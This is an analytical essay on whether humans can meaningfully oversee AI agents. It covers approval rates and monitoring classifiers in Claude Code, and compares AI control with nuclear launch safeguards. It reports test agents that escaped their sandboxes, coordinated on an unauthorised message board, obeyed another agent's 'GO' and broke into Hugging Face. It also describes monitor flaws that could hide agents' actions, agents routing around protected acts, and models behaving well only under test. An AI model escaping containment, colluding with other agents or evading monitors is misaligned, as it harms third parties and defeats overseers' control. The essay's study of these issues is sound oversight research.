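Claude Code originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, or 97 per cent by a later figure. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats the 93 per cent as a sign that the human is not a meaningful check. The rate alone cannot show this, because most requests are probably for routine commands that a careful user would also approve. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they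 were willing to refuse larger proposals.

Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from about 5 to 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on it, approving less in advance and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic adds that some of them may have been changing a default setting that did not suit them.

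Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a program called a classifier to sort the agent's actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

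Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had nothing at stake, so a programmer protecting her employer's database might be more careful. Still, the gap is very large, and the rate was lower in longer sessions, as one would expect from fatigue.

In the same study, also asking the testers to approve every command would have raised the share caught only from the classifier's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of these, or about 5 per cent. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

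Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscriptions from 14 August 2026, and in late October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing 20,000 actions a day

If a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the company would need 333 hours of review a day, or about 42 people working eight hours each. If 20 of the actions were dangerous and the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch about three.

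The company could instead send people only the actions that software finds suspicious. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions. At those rates it would stop about 80 harmless actions a day and 17 of the 20 dangerous ones. Two people could split these 97 actions and spend ten minutes on each. About one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so the reviewers would see enough real cases to stay in practice.

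The remaining three dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone checking them. There could easily be more, since Anthropic had only 52 real cases to test, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Auto mode involves people less than this. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue but sometimes asks the user. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

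### When people learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Some agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human directing them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Reading every message and file at one minute each would have taken about 30 people working full time for those five days.

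OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how late people learned what was happening.

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that agents had reached the internet against the rules.
2. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident. Those in charge did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. The repairs happened to erase it, and testing resumed.
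3. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.
4. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.
5. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
6. On 20 July, they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

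By 19 July there was little left to stop at Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity against the company had dropped sharply. Other agents had since turned to OpenAI's internal networks, where staff could still limit further damage by ending those runs.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests at any time, but for eight days after the break-in they did not know they needed to. The company used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already improved the system using what it learned from the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already failed to act on several warning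 signs, so another alert might not have been enough.

In one exchange, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's system seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Agents that must ask before doing something risky therefore also need a reliable way to recognise who is entitled to answer.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, which would stop an agent without human approval. A mistaken shutdown in a test wastes some work and computing time, so there is much less reason to require a human decision before such a shutdown than before a dangerous action.

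### Decisions to train and release

A human decision about release would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders who test only a finished model test too late. Apollo, a British company that tests AI systems, offers embedded evaluations itself, but the dates of the July incident support its argument.

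OpenAI has since paused training twice. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

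OpenAI's second pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing.

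The people making these decisions had days to think and test results to study, far more than a programmer has when approving a command. But OpenAI itself decided when it was "confident", and every day of delay cost it money.

OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For the company's Astra models, the rule covers all other tool use too. This should close the gap that left the July tests unmonitored.

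### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
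- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The layers make people responsible for the controls but, as described, do not require anyone to approve a training run or a release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a federal task force announced on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

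Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was receiving access much like an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. It can request removal only of certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

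The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had looser terms. Its three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked unpaid at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

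In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He supports the arrangement as a pilot but points out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

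Evaluators also depend on the companies in other ways. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who should pay them or who they should report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

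The reported terms of METR's access cover what its researchers can see and publish, but not whether they can stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Publication still makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a serious finding.

### Relying on a second machine

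The case for automated monitoring under human direction is that people make the decisions they can make well and leave the repetitive checking to software. People choose which actions are off limits, test the monitor and deal with the cases it passes to them. The monitor reads every action without tiring. When OpenAI later ran its own automatic reviewer on records of the July attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

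The objection is that the human now depends on a second machine, which may share the first one's faults. Anthropic's classifier is itself a Claude model. To make it more independent, the company shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and hides the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence its decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user could often settle that question in seconds, but the classifier does not ask once it has reached that conclusion.

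A monitor can also have security flaws. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that METR and Redwood found several in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

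Automated monitoring is probably still the better choice for routine actions, given how little the human testers caught, but its failures can be harder to notice. A tired reviewer misses occasional dangerous actions, and a colleague may catch the next one, whereas a flaw in a monitor can make it miss every action of a certain kind until someone tests for it.

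## Does the nuclear precedent transfer to AI?

People who argue about how to control AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their themes are the first attempts to control atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety rules. The rule that a person must order a launch is not among them, partly because Hatz left out works that propose extending existing law to AI in military decisions.

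Writers may also compare AI to nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to human approval. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the comparison partly because both technologies carry existential risks and because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. But two technologies can be equally dangerous and still need different rules. Certain features of a nuclear launch made it workable to require a human decision. Whether the same requirement would work for AI depends on how many of those features AI shares.

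### Five features of a nuclear launch

A nuclear launch is a single, recognisable act, and presidents have had to consider one so rarely that the government can build an elaborate procedure around the decision. If nobody acts, the missiles stay where they are, so a communications failure doesn't start a war. States own the weapons and decide who may go near them, and they enforce those limits with coded locks and two-person control. A president also knows roughly what a launch would do, even if he can't tell whether a warning of attack is true.

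These features were never perfect. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* notes that commanders could recall early bombers during the long flight to their targets but cannot recall missiles. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* adds that scientists underestimated the power of the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, which contaminated over 600 people with fallout.

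The table compares three uses of AI with a nuclear launch. Frontier agents are those built on the most capable models.

| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Civilian decisions | Frontier AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recognisable, rare act | Partly: switching the weapon on is recognisable, but many attacks may follow | No: recognisable but routine | Rarely: most tasks consist of many small actions |
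| Doing nothing is safe | Usually, but not for a ship under missile attack | Often not: the applicant goes without money or work | Usually |
| State custody | Mostly, though private companies supply the software | Only for public agencies | No |
| Locks can enforce the rule | Yes for activation, less easily for each attack | Possible but uncommon | Yes for some actions |
| The decider understands the act | Yes for a short attack in a clear area, less so for a long search | Usually the result, often not the score | Often a single command, seldom the combined effect |

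### Finding the equivalent of a launch

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to find one recognisable act in the work of AI agents. No step in the attack was comparable to turning a launch key. A person asked to approve each action would have seen a long series of short commands, and could have accepted most of them without recognising the overall plan.

Some decisions by developers are much closer to a launch. One is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. This is a single deliberate act that a company takes only occasionally, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because of such "one-way doors". But the manager who approves the release can't know what other people will do with the model, so he understands his act much less well than a president understands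 a launch.

In civilian decisions, the nuclear default of waiting for human approval can itself do harm. If a benefits office holds every claim until a clerk has approved it, a claimant may miss her rent while she waits. A rule that lets the computer grant claims by itself but requires a person to approve refusals would suit her better. The European Commission took much the same view of bank loans in the 1990s. Such a rule keeps the useful part of the nuclear default, which is that the harmful action has to wait. It doesn't help a warship under attack, where firing and holding fire can both kill people.

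Private companies, not states, hold the most capable AI models. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as government pressure on the company to remove its human-in-the-loop requirements. A legislature could impose such requirements on every large developer, but it would have much less power over someone who has downloaded an open model and can delete the approval step from their copy.

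Locks look more promising, as long as they are on whatever an AI agent might damage instead of on the agent. A permissive action link is inside the nuclear weapon, so it works no matter who has seized the weapon. Similarly, a company's payment server could reject any transfer above £10,000 unless it receives a code from a device in a manager's desk. An agent that has escaped its test environment, or has another agent's permission, still doesn't have the device. However, it might find a flaw in the server, and the lock protects only those owners who install it.

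### Human sign-off on a few irreversible acts

People who think the precedent transfers can concede most of these differences. Their best evidence is that rivals who agree on little else have accepted a simple principle, that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and China accepted it without first defining AI or settling what makes control meaningful. According to ChinaTalk, American officials worked for a couple of years to get the Chinese statement, which was much less detailed than the American pledge of 2022. Locks and launch procedures already supported the principle by requiring people to act before a weapon could be launched.

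An AI version would list a few irreversible acts, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model or deleting a hospital's backups. A named person would have to approve each one, and a lock would block it until they did. Approving every action an agent takes is impractical because there are too many, but if a company had five of these acts a day, two people could each spend an hour on every one.

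The best argument against applying the nuclear precedent to AI is that human control of nuclear weapons was easy to accept. President Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons in 1962 because his government feared unauthorized use by its own officers and its allies' soldiers. The 2024 joint statement with China required neither leader to give up anything he wanted. Requiring human approval for a list of AI actions would slow companies down and cost them money, and each country would suspect the other of ignoring the requirement.

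An agent might also get around the list. If deleting a database needs a signature, an agent trying to finish its task could instead overwrite the 50,000 records one at a time. Designers would have to define the protected act by its effect, for instance the loss of more than 1 per cent of the records in a day. That takes more work than stating a principle, but banks already set limits of this kind on payments. A company or a legislature could therefore adopt the proposal at home, but it would be much weaker as a pledge between rivals.

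### Danzig's objection

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the precedent gives people too much confidence in the final human decision. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he judges that keeping humans in the loop of new military technologies is "of little and declining benefit". He argues that armed forces want superior technology partly because it deters enemies, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Danzig expects complex and opaque systems to fail in ways their designers did not foresee, especially when they interact. He also expects rivals to copy these systems, often with lower safety standards.

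A person making the final decision can do little to catch an error if a machine has supplied all the evidence. Breaking Defense, which interviewed Danzig about the report, gives the example of software that blames Russia for a cyberattack on the American power grid when North Korea was responsible. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country. Nuclear weapons were easier to control in this respect, because they don't supply the evidence used to decide whether to launch them. They also can't copy themselves or rewrite the code that controls them.

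Earlier decisions can leave the final decider with no real choice. Danzig's example is the start of the First World War. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos.

Even an order to put people back in charge can fail. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army ordered its batteries out of automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died.

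Later writers apply the objection to nuclear weapons themselves. NTI (2025) reports its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, would reserve launch decisions for humans but worries about the AI used in the rest of the process. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) adds that autonomous weapons and decision-support software create new routes to nuclear escalation that the main risk-reduction efforts do not adequately address. For example, a drone that sank a submarine carrying nuclear missiles might start a nuclear crisis even if no computer played a part in the launch procedure.

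Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War Is an Illusion*, goes further and argues that human control is illusory because people don't really understand how AI works inside. This seems too strong, since a president doesn't understand a missile's electronics either. He needs a reliable idea of what the missile will do. Testers can provide that for an AI system in familiar conditions, though Danzig points out that military tests can't really reproduce what an enemy will do.

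Danzig's main point is harder to answer, but it does not justify dropping the human decision. A check that catches one error in 20 may be worth a few minutes if the error would kill thousands of people, provided nobody counts on it to catch the other 19. Danzig also still uses parts of the nuclear precedent. He takes the physical safeguards on nuclear weapons as a model for designing AI, and arms control as a model for dealing with China and Russia.

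### When a person makes things worse

A third group objects that adding a human decision can do harm. In the crash of Air France Flight 447, a minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, which the normal computer protections would have prevented, and all 228 people on board died.

National leaders make mistakes too. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among the biases that affect their decisions, and notes that many leaders of newer nuclear powers face few constraints from institutions or public opinion. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that even Kennedy at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba and then invade. Neither he nor his advisers knew that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear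 weapons.

Supporters of this view don't have to favour automated retaliation. In the *PONI Live Debate* (2025) at CSIS, a Washington think tank, one side argued for using AI in almost every part of nuclear command except the release of weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that software could let a president ask to spare certain targets and quickly see how many civilians the new plan would harm.

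The argument is especially strong for automatic stops. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that can suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and requiring a person to approve each suspension would make trading more dangerous. Foreign Policy (2018) warns that battlefields have nothing similar to prevent a "flash war".

One reply is that human weakness can be useful. The essay *Artificial intelligence and nuclear command control* argues that it played a key part in preventing inadvertent nuclear use. Someone afraid of starting a war has a reason to recheck the evidence. Kennedy's first preference in the Cuban missile crisis was dangerous, but he kept the crisis secret for a week, discussed it with his advisers and chose a naval blockade instead. A machine that carried out his first judgment at once would not have helped. The case shows the value of having time to think at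 least as much as the value of a human decision.

Machines also tend to fail together. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* observes that a soldier who turns traitor does only local damage, whereas hacked software can fail across a whole network. Suppose that 100 drones each have a pilot with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. On average, one drone will attack the wrong target. If all 100 instead run the same program, and on each mission there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw affects every drone, most missions will have no errors, but in the worst case all 100 drones will attack the wrong targets. The average number of errors is the same, but commanders can contain an error by one drone far more easily than errors by a hundred at once.

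For nuclear weapons, the same numbers make the program safer, because a single error is already a catastrophe. If 100 officers could each launch alone and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1 per cent for the program. Dividing decisions among many independent people is therefore safer only where mistakes stay small. Nuclear forces avoid this problem by requiring several people to agree.

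Tests with planted errors can often show whether the person or the machine is safer. Nobody can run a comparable test for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, because there are no real attacks to test on. The third position is therefore most convincing for frequent decisions with known results and least convincing for nuclear launch, the decision the nuclear rule was written for.

### What the absence of nuclear war proves

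No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, sets out the usual explanations: deterrence, a lack of situations where the weapons would be useful, a taboo against using them, and luck. He thinks each explains part of the record. If leaders hardly ever wanted to use the weapons, the safeguards against wrongful use were rarely tested, and their success is weaker evidence of how they would perform under strain.

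By itself, the number of years without nuclear war is weak evidence about the annual risk. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* counts 66 such years from 1955. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year throughout, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would have been about 52 per cent (0.99⁶⁶). At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 94 per cent. The record does little to distinguish the two rates, yet over an 85-year life the chance of nuclear war is 57 per cent at the higher rate and about 8 per cent at the lower.

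Hellman tries to learn more from near misses, using Concorde as an example. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crashes before July 2000, but its tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures pierced a fuel tank. That month, a burst tyre led to a fuel leak, a fire and a fatal crash. He applies similar reasoning to nuclear crises and estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 per cent a year.

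His figures depend heavily on judgment. He suggests a probability of about 25 per cent that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, and admits that nobody can give a precise number. The incident happened only once, so he cannot estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an engineer can with burst tyres.

Historians also disagree about how close the world has come to nuclear war. Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded from declassified documents and testimony that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, credited "plain dumb luck" for the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis, according to Nautilus. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had nearly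 always been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also argues against alarm, saying there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. By contrast, *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Tertrais's evidence concerns how carefully people behaved, but even careful people may have been lucky that no convincing false warning reached them at a bad moment. Human control most clearly deserves credit for the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, when people did not launch and a computer with the authority to do so might have. These cases are good evidence that a human decision was safer than automatic launch with the equipment of the time, but they do not show how often people would catch a more believable error.

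Some of the credit belongs to individuals more than to the rules they worked under. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. According to Hellman, he said, "I'm not starting World War III for you." An organisation that selects its officers for obedience can't count on refusals like this.

AI agents could provide better evidence, and much sooner. Bennett, writing in the same volume as Hellman, notes that airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced accidents by studying near misses, which are common enough in their fields to reveal patterns. Nuclear use may be the hardest disaster to study through near misses. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a day can learn more as airlines do, provided it treats small failures as warnings. In May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging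 Face, an OpenAI team found agents using an unauthorised message board, a warning similar to Concorde's burst tyres.

### The slogan, the institutions and the diplomacy

The phrase "human in the loop" is the easiest part of the precedent to copy. Hill and Gerras (2024) write that American leaders used it during the Cold War to calm public fears about nuclear weapons. Leaders can use it to calm fears about AI too, without changing how anyone works. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that even in nuclear policy, governments still have to clarify what their broad agreement on human oversight means for each function. Autonomous weapons and AI agents perform a much wider range of tasks, so the phrase specifies even less about how humans should oversee them.

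The institutions transfer better, though unevenly. Two-person control would suit rare decisions, such as publishing a model's weights or switching off the software that monitors agents, but would be wasted on routine commands. It would work especially well if the two people looked at different evidence. Locks transfer well when they protect the thing at risk, but they took decades to spread through the American arsenal, and a company racing its competitors may be no more willing to tolerate them than the generals were. Drills are easier for AI than for nuclear weapons, since a company can run thousands of realistic tests at little cost.

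Screening works for the employees who can copy a model or disable its safeguards, but less well for the model itself. An officer who deceives his examiners is only one officer among many, whereas a model that behaves well only during tests will be unreliable in every copy the company runs.

Civil nuclear power may offer AI policy better institutions to copy than the missile force does. Like AI systems, power stations run all day and often belong to private companies. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want nuclear command to borrow the approach of civil nuclear regulators, who judge a system by how much risk it poses and how well it performs. Hatz describes a similar proposal for AI, under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below a set level. Those risks are hard to measure because, while engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, nobody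 has comparable data on how a new AI model will behave.

Danzig thinks Cold War diplomacy made the world safer on balance, despite slow negotiations and imperfect results. There are nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s, and rivals have hotlines and inspections. Such agreements are harder to reach for AI because software is difficult to inspect and governments share no experience like Hiroshima that would persuade them of the danger. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* adds that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so quickly. According to one study in Hatz's review, verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on computer chips. Chip inspections might limit the size of the models a country trains, but they would not reveal whether a person approves what the models do.

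Rivals may get further by sharing safety methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which made sense because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Another study that Hatz reviews found that complex safety technology is harder to share because explaining it can expose secrets, so it requires a lot of trust. The design of a lock on a payment server is simple enough to publish, but details of how a company monitors its most capable models could help an attacker evade the monitoring. The United States and China would therefore probably have to start by sharing simpler methods and reporting accidents through their planned incident channel.
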